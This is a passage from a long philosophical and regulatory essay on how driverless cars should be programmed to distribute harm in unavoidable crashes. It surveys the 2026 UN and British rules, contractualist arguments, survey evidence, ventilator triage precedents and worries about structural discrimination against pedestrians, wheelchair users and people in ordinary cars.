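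Hölzer argues that the rules for Level 3 cars also matter for cars that never need a driver, because in an emergency the software has to decide in both. Asking a driver to take over a moment before the collision doesn't help. Hölzer also expects the rules for today's systems to shape the rules for later ones.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved two texts on cars that do all the driving themselves, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. There are two because countries belong to different treaties. Regulation 185 comes under a 1958 agreement, in which an authority approves a type of vehicle before it goes on sale and other member countries recognise the approval. Regulation 26 comes under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

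Regulation 185 is not yet in force. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified governments that they have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members do so, the regulation will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 and take effect the same day. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News had expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote.

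Global Technical Regulation 26 needs no such waiting period, but it doesn't bind manufacturers directly. NHTSA, the American road-safety agency, explains in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that each country is expected to begin adopting some or all of such a regulation into its own law. A country that can't must explain why in writing. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until at least July 2027. Its proposed topics include roadworks and accessible design, but none is devoted to unavoidable harm.

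Both texts focus on how a manufacturer shows that its system is safe. The manufacturer has to run an audited safety management system, monitor its cars on the road and report on their performance. It also has to submit a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the drafting group's Japanese co-chair told delegates in March that the drafts relied more on these requirements than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

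The standard requires the vehicle to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It demands a lot in the seconds before a crash becomes unavoidable, when a careful driver might have seen the two pedestrians waiting at the kerb and slowed down. It is much less useful once the only options are to hit the pedestrians, the cyclist or the wall, because careful drivers could disagree about what to do or have no time to think.

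The January draft of the global regulation included a provision for when "a collision cannot be avoided", according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The provision set out what the driving system "shall aim" to do. A duty to aim for a result is weaker than a duty to achieve it, and it would leave the manufacturer to argue in its safety case that the software aims for the required result. The approved text may differ, because the drafts still had unsettled passages in March, which delegates finished by June.

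Delegates also had to consider who counts as a road user. In May an expert from Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition. Some others asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the meeting put off the decision. If animals did count, any provision that protected "other road users" without ranking them would give a dog the same protection as a cyclist, so the regulation would need something like Germany's priority for human life.

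### Britain's safety principles

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to be satisfied that a self-driving vehicle can travel autonomously, safely and legally before it can use the roads. The Act also requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles and to take particular account of it when they authorise a vehicle. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads safer overall.

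The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) set out the government's draft for consultation in June 2026. The draft said vehicles should match careful and competent human drivers rather than do better, partly because nobody had defined a higher standard. Several of its ten principles bear on unavoidable harm. Vehicles should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, behave predictably, and interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision. They should also reduce risk to occupants and other road users while avoiding "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group". If a safety risk arises, they should try to minimise the potential for harm.

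In the invented crash, the principle of minimising harm favours steering into the wall if harm means expected deaths. The principle of predictability favours braking instead, because other road users expect a car to stay in its lane. The draft doesn't rank its principles, so it provides no way to decide which should prevail.

The phrase about disproportionate risk adds to the German approach because it covers the pattern of harm across groups as well as the single crash. A fleet that hit the cyclist in every crash of this kind seems to be what the principle forbids. But the draft gives no baseline for measuring an increase in risk. If the same cars drove so well that cyclists' overall risk fell by half, their manufacturer could claim to have reduced the danger to cyclists, even though its software steered into them every time someone had to be hit. Ministers must report each year on how authorised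 vehicles perform, but annual crash totals would hardly reveal the pattern because such crashes are rare.

The department left three proposed principles out of the draft. It thought the ability to drive without human monitoring was already implied, and cyber resilience and explainability belonged elsewhere in the regulatory system. It also decided against principles on passenger safety (such as checking seat belts), passenger wellbeing, software updates, cooperation with investigations and sharing lessons from incidents. Other parts of the system, such as the conditions of a vehicle's authorisation, are supposed to cover these.

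Leaving out explainability matters most for trolley cases, because a record that a car braked doesn't show whether it did so to protect its passenger. The Act gives the authorities powers to demand data and set up independent investigations, but these will help only if the data includes the paths the car rejected.

The principles also draw on a narrow range of opinion. The Department for Transport received 80 responses to an earlier call for evidence, including 11 from safety and road-user groups and 7 from vehicle developers or manufacturers. None came from a disability group or a university, although under the draft, vehicles should be considerate around disabled people.

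### Rules that code can follow

Leon Sütfeld, Jake Bronson and Lando Kirchmair argued in 2025 that regulation of automated vehicles needs to be written for code rather than for humans. Hölzer discusses their article and takes from it his demand for a precise definition of ethically acceptable behaviour. A person told to reduce harm can work out roughly what that means in the circumstances, but a programmer has to decide in advance which injuries count, how to compare them and how much to discount an uncertain one. If the law doesn't settle these questions, the programmer or her employer will.

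In the invented crash, one company's software minimises expected deaths and would steer the car into the wall, while another's uses the simplified Munich formula with equal weights and would brake. Both companies could tell a German inspector that their software reduces harm.

Even Regulation 157 is only partly ready to code. A planner can check whether its path crosses someone else's, as far as its predictions are right. To check whether another driver would have to slow down "unmanageably", it needs a figure for how much braking a driver can manage. A British paper from September 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, identifies a related problem in Regulation 185. Some of the regulation's requirements have no matching provision for assessing them, so inspectors have no agreed way to check that manufacturers have met them.

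There are serious reasons to leave manufacturers some discretion, and Paulo and Kirchmair accept some of them. They want the law to set clear requirements that restrain companies' self-interest but leave engineers room to find the best technical solution. A numerical limit meant to improve safety can have the opposite effect, as a stricter cap on risk did in Geisslinger's simulations. The British government rejected a numerical safety target because early fleets would be too small for anyone to tell whether they had met it.

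Some software also has no setting for the number. Japan told the UN drafting group in October 2026 that driving systems increasingly use a single AI model for everything from perception to decisions, and that investigators may be unable to reproduce what such a system did or find out why. The Netherlands has proposed regulating AI by how a company manages its data, testing and updates, partly so that authorities needn't approve a model again after each update. This would be practical, but a company could manage all of these well and still build cars that prioritize their passengers over other people.

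Giving carmakers discretion isn't neutral, because they sell to the people inside the car, while pedestrians have no say in which model drives towards them. If each company chooses its own formula, pedestrians also can't know what to expect. The UN rules allow countries to be stricter. China's delegate said in January that her country's regulation would build on the global draft and add more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

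Much of this disagreement confuses how a car should estimate risk with how much each person's risk should count. Engineers know far more than legislators about estimating risk, and their methods will keep changing. How much a passenger's life should count against a cyclist's isn't a technical question, and legislators can settle it by law without specifying any software. A law could, for example, require a car to count everyone's risk of death equally and forbid it to add more than a fixed amount of risk to anyone who wasn't already in danger. An inspector could test compliance with both rules in simulation, even if the car ran on a single neural network.

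Legislators would still have to choose the limit. In the earlier case of the three pedestrians and the oncoming van, crossing the centre line gave the van's driver a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. A limit of 1 in 1,000 would allow the car to cross the line and save the pedestrians, but a limit of 1 in 10,000 would require it to stay in its lane, and one or two of the pedestrians would probably die.

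## The case that a general rule can be fair without being perfect

Whatever limit legislators choose, some crash will occur in which a different one would have been better. Defenders of general rules accept this but deny that it makes a rule unfair. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. No rule gives the best result in every crash.
2. If people know a rule in advance and it applies to everyone, its makers may still be able to justify it to each person, including those it later harms.
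3. So a bad result in one crash doesn't show that the rule is unfair.

The rules considered so far support the first step. Minimising expected deaths can send a car into a cyclist because her good helmet makes her more likely to survive. Leben's maximin can expose ten pedestrians to a 40% risk of death to reduce a passenger's risk by one percentage point. A designer could try the instruction "do whatever is best in this crash", but to program it she would have to decide what makes one outcome better than another, which would give her another general rule.

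Even a rule that always made the right choice would often turn out badly. Suppose hitting the wall is right in the invented crash because it has the fewest expected deaths. The passenger still has a 50% chance of dying. If the car brakes instead, there is a 42% chance that both pedestrians survive, assuming their chances are independent. So in about one such crash in five, the passenger dies when braking would have killed nobody. Her death is bad luck and doesn't make the rule unfair. The cyclist's helmet is a harder case, because the car picks her out as its designers intended. The second step of the argument has to cover her as well.

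### Everyone's interest before the event

One version of the second step answers a worry that Patrick Lin raised. He imagined that driverless cars halved American road deaths, from 32,000 a year to 16,000. The cars might do this by saving 20,000 people who would otherwise have died and killing 4,000 who would otherwise have lived, which looks like trading some lives for others.

In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) think a liberal state may not violate one person's basic rights to benefit others, however many. But they deny that introducing autonomous vehicles would sacrifice anyone. They argue that whether a choice is in your interest depends on the risks at the time you make it. If flying from Egypt to South Africa is safer than sailing, a friend who tells you to fly has given you good advice even if the plane crashes. Similarly, a glued-in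 windscreen may occasionally delay rescuers until a driver bleeds to death, but having one was still in her interest. They add the condition that no identifiable group's risk goes up.

The invented figures below illustrate the condition. They give deaths per ten million hours of travel for human driving and for two fleets of driverless cars, one following rule M in a crash and the other rule D.

| | Human driving | Rule M | Rule D |
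|---|---:|---:|---:|
| An hour in a car | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| An hour on foot | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Someone who spends 80% of travel time in cars | 5.8 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Someone who only walks | 9 | 6 | 5 |

The third row is a weighted average, which for human driving is (0.8 × 5) + (0.2 × 9) = 5.8. Over 60 years at 500 hours a year, this person's risk of dying on the road is about 1.7% with human drivers, 0.8% under M and 1.3% under D. For the person who only walks, the figures are 2.7%, 1.8% and 1.5%. Both rules are safer than human driving for everyone, however they divide their time, though the walker would prefer D and the motorist would prefer M.

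If the table were complete, either fleet would meet the condition, but averages can hide a group whose risk has risen. Suppose 2% of pedestrians use a kind of wheelchair that the cars' sensors often miss, and their risk under M is 11 instead of 9. If other pedestrians face a risk of about 5.9, the average is still 6. The company can't truthfully tell the wheelchair users that the cars were in their interest. It therefore has to look for such groups before it can rely on this argument, and it will never be sure it has found them all.

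Someone who only walks might also object to the baseline. She might say that cars should never have exposed her to a risk of 9, so cutting it to 6 reduces a wrong without making the remaining risk fair. Most of the improvement in the table may also come from better ordinary driving. A fleet that seldom crashed could be safer than human drivers for everyone and still have an appalling rule for the crashes it did have. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's argument is convincing as a defence of introducing driverless cars, which was its purpose, but it gives much less support to any particular crash rule. In *Selbstfahrende Autos und Trolley-Probleme*, Hevelke (2016) turned to programs that weigh potential victims against one another, and treated the danger of raising some groups' risk as a central issue.

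### Should owners choose their own setting?

A rule that applies to everyone leaves no room for personal choice, which some philosophers think people should have. In *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, Nyholm (2018) reports Jason Millar's view that a car should act as a proxy for its owner's moral outlook, and Giuseppe Contissa and colleagues' proposal for an "ethical knob" that the user can turn. Lin calls adjustable settings a terrible idea, partly because someone might choose a setting on racist grounds.

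Gogoll and Müller object that personal settings would leave even selfish owners worse off. Pan (2022), in *Autonomous cars*, a set of slides on their paper, gives an example in which one car carries two people, another carries one, and everyone in one of the cars must die. Each car is equally likely to be the one whose software decides. If both protect their own occupants, one person dies half the time and two die the other half, so expected deaths are 1.5. If both minimise deaths, the lone traveller always dies, so expected deaths are 1.

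Suppose you are equally likely to be any of the three people, and your car follows your setting. The same example then gives your chance of dying under each combination.

| Your car | Other car minimises deaths | Other car protects its occupants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Minimises deaths | 33% | 67% |
| Protects its occupants | 17% | 50% |

You are safer if your car protects you, whatever the other car does. The other car's owner can reason the same way, so you both end up at 50% when you could both have had 33%. A compulsory setting prevents this *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off.

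The argument is good, but it assumes you are equally likely to occupy any seat. A person who always drives alone dies every time if both cars minimise deaths, and half the time if both protect their occupants, so she would vote against the compulsory setting. Pedestrians have no setting to choose. They may well benefit when owners stop protecting themselves regardless of the harm to others, but they aren't parties to the bargain, so it can be good for owners without being fair to pedestrians.

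Nyholm suggests a compromise in which the law sets limits and owners may be more altruistic within them. An owner could set her car to swerve into a wall in cases where the law doesn't require it. People outside the car would have little reason to complain, but a child riding with her might. *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* rejects both personal and compulsory settings and argues for having none. A car without an explicit setting still puts somebody at risk when it brakes or swerves, even if having no settings would spare legislators an awkward debate.

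### Rules that accept some failures

Bryant Walker Smith, an expert on the law of automated driving, defends imperfect rules on practical grounds in *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* (Robohub, 2015). He suggests giving weights to a few general instructions, such as slowing down, avoiding people, avoiding obstacles and staying in the lane. A car that follows them will sometimes do the wrong thing, but so would a car with a more refined rule, because it can't be certain how many people are in the next vehicle or what its driver will do. When he wrote, emergency systems that brake or steer for a human driver were already saving lives, even though they sometimes reacted to objects that weren't there and missed real ones.

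Smith thinks the more important question is how safe driverless cars must be before companies may sell them. Lin's figures show why waiting for a perfect crash rule could be a mistake. Suppose 1% of the 16,000 remaining deaths occur in trolley cases. A perfect rule could then save at most 160 people a year. If finding it delayed the cars by a year, the delay would cost 16,000 lives, and the better rule would need a century to make up for them. (This assumes that every car is replaced at once, which would never happen, but a slower changeover would reduce both figures.)

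So there is a strong case for starting with a tolerable rule and improving it later. That doesn't show the first rule is fair, since a company could use the same calculation to excuse a rule that always favoured its customers. Smith's instructions also need weights, which affect who is put at risk. In the invented example, if avoiding people counts for more than avoiding obstacles or staying in the lane, the car hits the wall. The passenger bears the risk because she isn't in front of the sensors.

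Jenkins (2016), in *The "good enough" ethical setting for self-driving cars*, wants to narrow the candidate rules to those that are technically feasible, morally justified and legally defensible, and hopes that people with different moral views can accept what is left. He doubts that any proposal will avoid counterintuitive verdicts. In one of his examples, a driver plays "chicken" by driving on the wrong side of the road, straight at a driverless car. A car that minimised total harm might endanger its own law-abiding passengers to protect him. If the car gave his safety less weight because he was breaking the law, somebody would have to decide how much less, and whether a driver slightly over the speed limit should lose any protection.

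This approach is better at excluding rules than at choosing one. A rule that ranks people by social status fails, and in Germany a rule that puts occupants first also fails. Several of the other rules would probably pass. The approach also needs a standard for how many odd verdicts are too many. A rule that occasionally treats random people strangely seems easier to accept than one that treats the same people slightly less strangely every time, even if both cause equal harm.

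### What people approve of and what they would buy

A rule that everyone could accept in theory may still appeal to hardly anybody. Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan tested this in 2015 in six online surveys of 1,928 Americans and published the results in 2016 as *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*. Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* reprints the paper with notes.

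In the first survey, 76% of 182 participants said it was more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. The second survey varied the number of pedestrians from one to a hundred. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved.

The third survey asked people to imagine riding with someone else, such as a relative. They still tended to think the sacrifice was moral. They also rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car, on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them and a family member. In the fourth survey, participants divided 100 points among different algorithms. The one that killed its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a setting for other people's cars, but 33 for a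 car they would buy themselves.

So far this is what Gogoll and Müller's argument predicts. People approve of a common rule and would like to be exempt from it. But people in a prisoner's dilemma should also welcome a law that binds everyone, and these participants didn't. In the fifth survey, average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint in every scenario, although people minded it less for algorithms than for human drivers. In the sixth, the median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that regulation might cause more deaths than it prevented, by putting people off a safer technology.

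The surveys are good evidence that what people admire conflicts with what they want for themselves, but weaker evidence against a compulsory rule. Participants had to picture their own certain death, or a relative's, without learning how much the rule would lower their overall risk, which is the fact that matters to Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin. Krügel and colleagues, whose participants accepted some risk for the sake of other road users, suggest that the dilemma may be less severe when the choice involves risk instead of certain death. Nyholm adds that hardly any participants had experience of driverless cars, and that nobody asked them for their reasons. He also points out that "harm-minimising cars for everyone else, and protective ones for us" couldn't be a moral principle. The question about buying also matters less now, since people who take a driverless taxi neither own the car nor choose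 its settings.

### Can the rule be justified to the person it harms?

All of these defences assume that a rule treats people fairly if it gives each of them good enough prospects. Scanlon's moral theory, *contractualism*, provides a way to test that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the theory, an act is wrong if it would be ruled out by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object only on their own behalf, so a million headaches can't add up to a stronger objection than one death. A person's objection fails if every alternative would place a much greater burden on somebody else.

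Contractualists disagree about whether to measure a person's burden before the outcome of a risk is known (ex ante) or after (ex post). Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses the example of ten million people who never fly but live under flight paths, each with a one in a million chance of severe injury from falling debris. Judged ex ante, each has a tiny complaint, which the benefits to travellers easily outweigh. Judged ex post, about ten people will be badly hurt, and any of them has a stronger complaint than a traveller who has to stay at home. The ex post view therefore seems to forbid air travel, and it would forbid ordinary driving for the same reason.

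It also gives no help in choosing a crash rule. Somebody will eventually die under every rule considered here, so the worst complaint is always the same. Aaron James describes the resulting dilemma in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012). If contractualists count actual outcomes, they can hardly justify any risky policy, but if they count only expected outcomes, it is unclear how their advice differs from adding up harms and benefits.

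Johann Frick defends the ex ante view with an example that Rüger (2018) describes and criticises in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*. A virus will kill a million children unless they all get the same vaccine. The first vaccine saves every child but paralyses one leg. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of complete recovery and a 0.1% chance of death, so about a thousand will die. Suppose a life with a paralysed leg is worth 8 on a scale where full health is 10 and death is 0. The first vaccine gives each child 8, and the second gives each an expected value of 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. Anyone choosing for a single child would pick the second, and the same reasoning holds for every child. Afterwards, a doctor can tell any bereaved family that the choice was the best one for their child at the time. Scanlon, who originally held the ex post view, changed his mind after reading an early version of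 Frick's paper.

Frick's answer is different if doctors know which children will die, not just that some will. A third vaccine cures 999,000 children but can't help a thousand whose names are on a list. Those thousand have no chance of being cured, so nobody can tell them that the vaccine was in their interest.

Rüger doubts that this difference can matter so much. He imagines a villain who will either kill one of 26 hostages or disfigure the other 25, leaving each of them with a life worth 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is the one who would die, you should save her and let the others suffer the lesser harm. But if the hostages are in opaque boxes and nobody knows who is where, letting the villain kill one gives each hostage an expected value of 9.62, against 9.52 for the alternative. On Frick's view you should now let one die, but Rüger can't see why hiding who is in which box should change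 what you ought to do.

Frick's defenders could reply that, on those figures, every hostage would have asked for that choice. This seems a fair answer as long as nobody can find out who is in which box. If someone could easily look and didn't, her ignorance would be a poor excuse. Frick himself appeals to justifiable limits on how much effort finding out should take. Likewise, a company that never tested its sensors on the wheelchair users they miss could truthfully say it did not know whom its cars would hit, but it could have found out with little effort.

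Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, goes further. He compares two ways of averting a disaster, each of which will kill one of forty million Californians. In one, a dust cloud kills the only person with a certain genetic predisposition. In the other, a roulette wheel picks the victim at random. Nobody can name the victim in advance in either case, but with the dust it is already settled who will die. Steuwer thinks that person has a full complaint against using the dust, whereas with the wheel each Californian can complain only of a one-in-forty-million risk. If he is right, averaging the wheelchair users' risk with everyone else's would be unfair to them even if no test could have identified them.

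Most road users are more like the people under the wheel, because when legislators write a crash rule, nothing yet determines who will be in front of which car. But a second before the crash, the car has detected particular people, and the ex ante view can then lead to a different answer. Harsanyi's chooser, who is equally likely to be any of the four people in the invented crash, would want a rule that sends the car into the wall. Once everyone is in place, the passenger faces a 50% risk if the car hits the wall, while nobody faces more than a 35% risk if it brakes. She then has the strongest complaint, so the car should brake.

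A defender of general rules has to explain why the earlier judgement should prevail. One reason is that the passenger has benefited from the rule on every other journey, including those on foot, and can't fairly reject it when it goes against her. In a related case from Rüger, doctors have chosen one of two vaccines, each of which will fail a different thousand children, and then learn the names of the children their choice won't help. He thinks learning the names gives them no reason to switch. That seems right, but it only helps the defender if the original choice was fair. A passenger who never walks anywhere could deny that it was, because she was never equally likely to be one of the pedestrians.

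Improving everyone's prospects isn't enough to make a rule fair. Harris's survival lottery would improve everyone's chances of living by killing some healthy people for their organs, but most people still think that would be wrong. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* lists objectionable rules among the problems of the ex ante view, and proposes counting both the harms that occur and the risks people have to live with. A crash rule is easier to defend than the lottery if the car steers away from one danger without using anybody's body to stop it. But then part of the justification comes from a limit on how the car may treat people rather than from their prospects.

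### What the victims can claim afterwards

Endörfer's own objection to the ex ante view concerns Jeb, a farmer who never flies and loses an arm to falling debris. Most people think somebody owes him compensation for the arm. But if his only complaint is about a one in a million risk, he seems to be owed only a millionth of that amount. Suppose an arm is worth $1 million. Paying $1 to each of the ten million people under the flight paths would cost $10 million, and so would paying $1 million to each of the ten people who are hurt. Jeb could rightly object that the first scheme doesn't compensate him for his arm.

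People who look only at their own prospects could still choose the second scheme, since any sensible person would give up a dollar now to get proper support if she lost an arm. Before anyone knows who will be hurt, a crash rule with insurance is better for everyone than the same rule without it, so a road user could reasonably reject a rule that left its victims with nothing.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin recommend something similar for driverless cars. They think it would be wrong to blame the person in the car, because she did the same as every other user and was unlucky. They think all users should share the cost, through a tax or compulsory insurance that might depend on how far they travel. This would partly answer the complaint of someone who only walks, because the people who benefit from the cars would pay for the harm. The payments can't compensate the dead, so they make a rule fairer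 to the injured and to bereaved families than to the people who die.

### Ventilators as a precedent

Hospitals have already had to write rules for choosing between lives. In 2015 New York State's Task Force on Life and the Law published guidelines for a flu pandemic with too few ventilators. They rank patients by their chance of surviving the acute illness, using a clinical score for organ failure. If several patients have the same priority, the hospital draws lots. Doctors may not favour health workers or, in general, younger patients, though a child may come before an adult when their chances are equal. A triage officer or committee makes the decision, so that no doctor has to choose between her own patient and someone else's.

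These guidelines are imperfect because a score can't predict exactly who will live, so some patients who would have survived with a ventilator will die without one. The state can still tell their families that it published the rule before anyone fell ill, that the rule would have applied to anyone, and that it gave people in general a better chance than first come, first served.

The precedent supports having a general rule more than it supports any particular rule for cars. A hospital with too few ventilators mostly chooses whom to help, like Foot's doctor with the scarce drug, while a rule for cars determines whom a car hits. The guidelines come closer to the car's situation when they allow a hospital to take a ventilator from one patient and give it to another with better prospects. Even then, the hospital reassesses patients after 48 hours and again after 120, so it can correct an early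 mistake, whereas a car can't undo a swerve.

Publishing a rule and applying it to everyone does not always make it acceptable. Alabama's older criteria suggested that people with severe intellectual disabilities might be poor candidates for ventilators. In 2020, after federal civil-rights officials opened a review, the state agreed to remove the criteria from its websites. The criteria were public and applied to everyone, but people with such disabilities knew long before any pandemic that the criteria would count against them.

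## The objection that a general rule leaves conflicts between people unresolved

People with severe intellectual disabilities could tell in advance that Alabama's criteria would count against them. Any crash rule puts many people in that position, though to a much smaller degree. Under either of the invented rules M and D, everyone is safer than with human drivers, but people who mostly drive do better under M and people who only walk do better under D. We therefore can't choose between the two rules on the grounds that they benefit everyone.

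Choosing the rule that leads to fewer deaths would settle the conflict, but a walker might resent the result. Switching from M to D adds two deaths for every ten million hours people spend in cars and prevents one for every ten million hours they spend on foot. D therefore leads to fewer deaths only in a town where people spend more than twice as long walking as in cars. Elsewhere, a walker has to accept the rule that is worse for her because her neighbours drive so much.

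Critics object that general rules don't settle distributive conflicts, in which one person's risk falls only because another's rises. They can accept that a rule may be public, apply to everyone and make everyone safer. But whoever sets the rule still owes the person who loses a reason why her claim gave way and the other person's didn't. "The rule is good for people in general" isn't such a reason, because it would be equally true of a rule that favored her.

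### What the rules choose in the invented crash

The table lists the main rules and what each would make the car do in the crash involving two pedestrians, a cyclist and a passenger.

| Rule | Car's action | Reason | Expected deaths | Highest individual risk |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Fewest expected deaths | Hits the wall | Lowest total | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Maximin | Brakes | Lowest risk for the worst-off | 0.70 | 0.35 |
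| Duty of care | Brakes | The pedestrians created the conflict | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Braking by default | Brakes | Swerving is less predictable | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Passenger first | Brakes | The passenger is safe | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Equal odds for each action | Draws lots | No action gets priority | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Equal risk for each person | Draws weighted lots | No person gets priority | 0.61 | 0.15 |

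The car brakes under four of the rules, but for unrelated reasons, so a change in the risks could easily end their agreement. If each pedestrian's risk rose from 0.35 to 0.55, the car would steer into the wall under maximin but still brake under the duty of care.

A designer might hope to combine the most attractive ideas in the table, which are to have as few deaths as possible, to do the best for whoever does worst, and to give each person an equal chance. To see why she can't, let *b*, *l* and *w* be the probabilities that the car brakes, swerves left and hits the wall, with *b* + *l* + *w* = 1. Expected deaths are

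0.70*b* + 0.60*l* + 0.50*w*

and this total reaches its minimum only when *w* = 1, so the car must always hit the wall. If the worst case means the highest risk anyone faces once the car has acted, the best worst case requires *b* = 1. Equal chances require 0.35*b* = 0.60*l* = 0.50*w*, so the car must sometimes do each of the three. No choice of probabilities meets even two of these conditions.

Counting the draw itself as part of people's prospects helps a little. The equal-risk lottery then also minimizes the highest risk anyone faces, which no set of probabilities can bring below about 0.15. But expected deaths are still 0.61 instead of 0.50, so doing the best for the worst-off person means more deaths on average.

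Compromises are possible, but they also put people at risk. Suppose the designer caps anyone's overall risk at 0.30. She can then reduce expected deaths to 0.54 at best, by having the car hit the wall six times in ten and the cyclist four times in ten. The cyclist has reason to object. She is the only one of the four who neither broke a rule nor benefits from the car, and the compromise endangers her because hitting her kills fewer people on average than braking.

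Some philosophers think machine designers should trust general principles more than their reactions to particular cases. That advice doesn't help here, because the principles conflict.

### The same people every time

Kamm (2024) asks whether people may redirect a flood from a large city towards a small country town, even if they may not kill in other ways to save the city. Many would say yes. Now suppose the river floods every spring and engineers redirect it towards the same town each time. Each decision spares more people than it harms, but after twenty years the same few families have borne every flood, which gives them a complaint that the victims of a single flood would not have.

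Liu (2018) points out in *Three Types of Structural Discrimination Introduced by Autonomous Vehicles* that software can create this pattern on the road. Human drivers react to emergencies differently, so the harm they do falls on different people, but a fleet that runs the same code makes the same choice every time. If it hits a motorcyclist with a helmet instead of one without because she is more likely to survive, careful motorcyclists will bear the extra danger wherever the fleet drives. This could happen even if companies don't share code, because learning systems with similar goals may settle on similar behaviour when they drive on similar roads.

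Liu doubts that discrimination law would cover this, because nobody may have intended it. In *Memphis v. Greene* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that even a clearly unequal effect did not prove discriminatory intent. This is a serious obstacle under the American constitution but a smaller one in Europe, where the law also prohibits some unintended indirect discrimination. Britain's draft principle against a disproportionate increase in risk to any group wouldn't depend on intent either.

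Letting companies use different rules would spread the harm between passengers and pedestrians only if the rules differed enough. If half the cars in the invented crash hit the wall and half braked, a hundred such crashes would kill about 25 passengers and 35 pedestrians, so neither group would bear all the harm. This would in effect be a lottery with odds set by market share. But companies don't pick their rules at random. Because they all sell to passengers, their rules are likely to differ less than human drivers' reactions do, and to favor the same group.

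For some people, the repeated burden begins before any crash rule applies. *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in AVs*, Moura's brief for an American disability-rights organisation, examines bias in how driverless cars detect pedestrians. If a car travelling at 30 miles an hour recognises a wheelchair user half a second late, it goes almost seven metres further before it brakes. Even under an impartial crash rule, she would face more crashes than other people.

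Some patterns avoid this unfairness. A car that brakes in its lane always endangers whoever is in front, but over a lifetime most people are sometimes in front of a car and sometimes inside one. Liu's argument is strongest when people can't move in and out of the group that bears the harm, or can do so only by giving up a sensible precaution, such as wearing a helmet.

### People in ordinary cars

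Driverless and human-driven cars will share the roads for years. In *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, Berkey is concerned about people who can't afford to switch. In one of his examples, a bus driver on a cliff road swerves into the other lane to avoid an animal, just as a driverless car comes round the bend. If the car carries on, the bus driver will almost certainly swerve back, and the bus will then have a 90% chance of going over the cliff with all 31 people on board. If the car steers into the cliff wall, its one occupant has a 10% chance of dying, and the bus will almost certainly get through safely. Expected deaths are about 28 in the first case and fewer than one in the second.

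Software that put the occupant first would keep going, because it could predict that the human driving the bus would try to get out of the way. The bus driver has no time to make a similar prediction about the car. If driverless cars always used this advantage to protect their occupants, the harm in mixed crashes would fall mainly on people in ordinary vehicles, who would probably be poorer. Berkey imagines that driverless cars crash 70% less often, but that when they collide with ordinary cars, the people in the ordinary cars die five times as often.

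Everyone might still be safer than before, but Berkey doesn't think that is enough to justify the arrangement if another design would prevent at least as many deaths and share the benefit more evenly. He would accept the unequal improvement if the only alternative were no improvement. This is the right way to treat the comparison with human driving. It shows that having driverless cars is better than having none, but a person who loses under one design can compare it with the other designs the company could have chosen.

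Berkey's own solution partly supports general rules. He argues that minimising total harm tends to equalise people's risks, because people seldom know beforehand where they will be in a crash. He admits exceptions, such as a commuter who uses a road in only one direction, when minimising harm there usually endangers traffic on that side. The argument works well between people in different cars but much less well between motorists and pedestrians, because someone who never drives knows she will be the pedestrian. In any case, Berkey thinks people in vehicles should bear more of the risk than pedestrians and cyclists, because vehicles create most of the danger on the road.

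Berkey's conclusion also depends on who can afford the safer cars. If driverless cars cost no more than ordinary ones, he thinks their users could fairly claim some priority, because people who still drove themselves would be choosing to endanger others. Driverless taxis may bring that situation closer, since riders don't have to buy a car, though he expected rides to be expensive at first. The same rule could therefore become more or less fair as prices change.

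Berkey is less convincing about what companies should do in the meantime. He thinks it would be wrong for any company to be the first to sell cars that always prioritize their occupants, but that once one has done so, it is probably permissible for the others to follow, since their customers would otherwise just go to a competitor. However, some customers would stay with a company that refused, and the people their cars met on the road would be safer. Berkey would prefer a law, which would remove the problem.

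### A complaint that good prospects don't answer

Kamm's driverless ambulance, which Nyholm describes, is a harder case for anyone who justifies rules by people's prospects. Its programmers must program it either to always get dying patients to hospital as fast as possible, even if it hits pedestrians, or to never do so. Suppose the fast setting saves fifty patients a year and kills five pedestrians who don't get out of the way. If everyone has the same chance of needing the ambulance and the same chance of being in its path, the fast setting improves everyone's chance of survival. But an ambulance driver who saw a pedestrian trapped in the road and drove over her would be doing something terrible, even if stopping meant the patient died.

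Few of us object to real ambulances speeding and going through red lights, though this must occasionally kill people. But their drivers still stop for a person in front of them. Good prospects may justify exposing people to a risk without justifying everything a machine might do to them once it has detected them.

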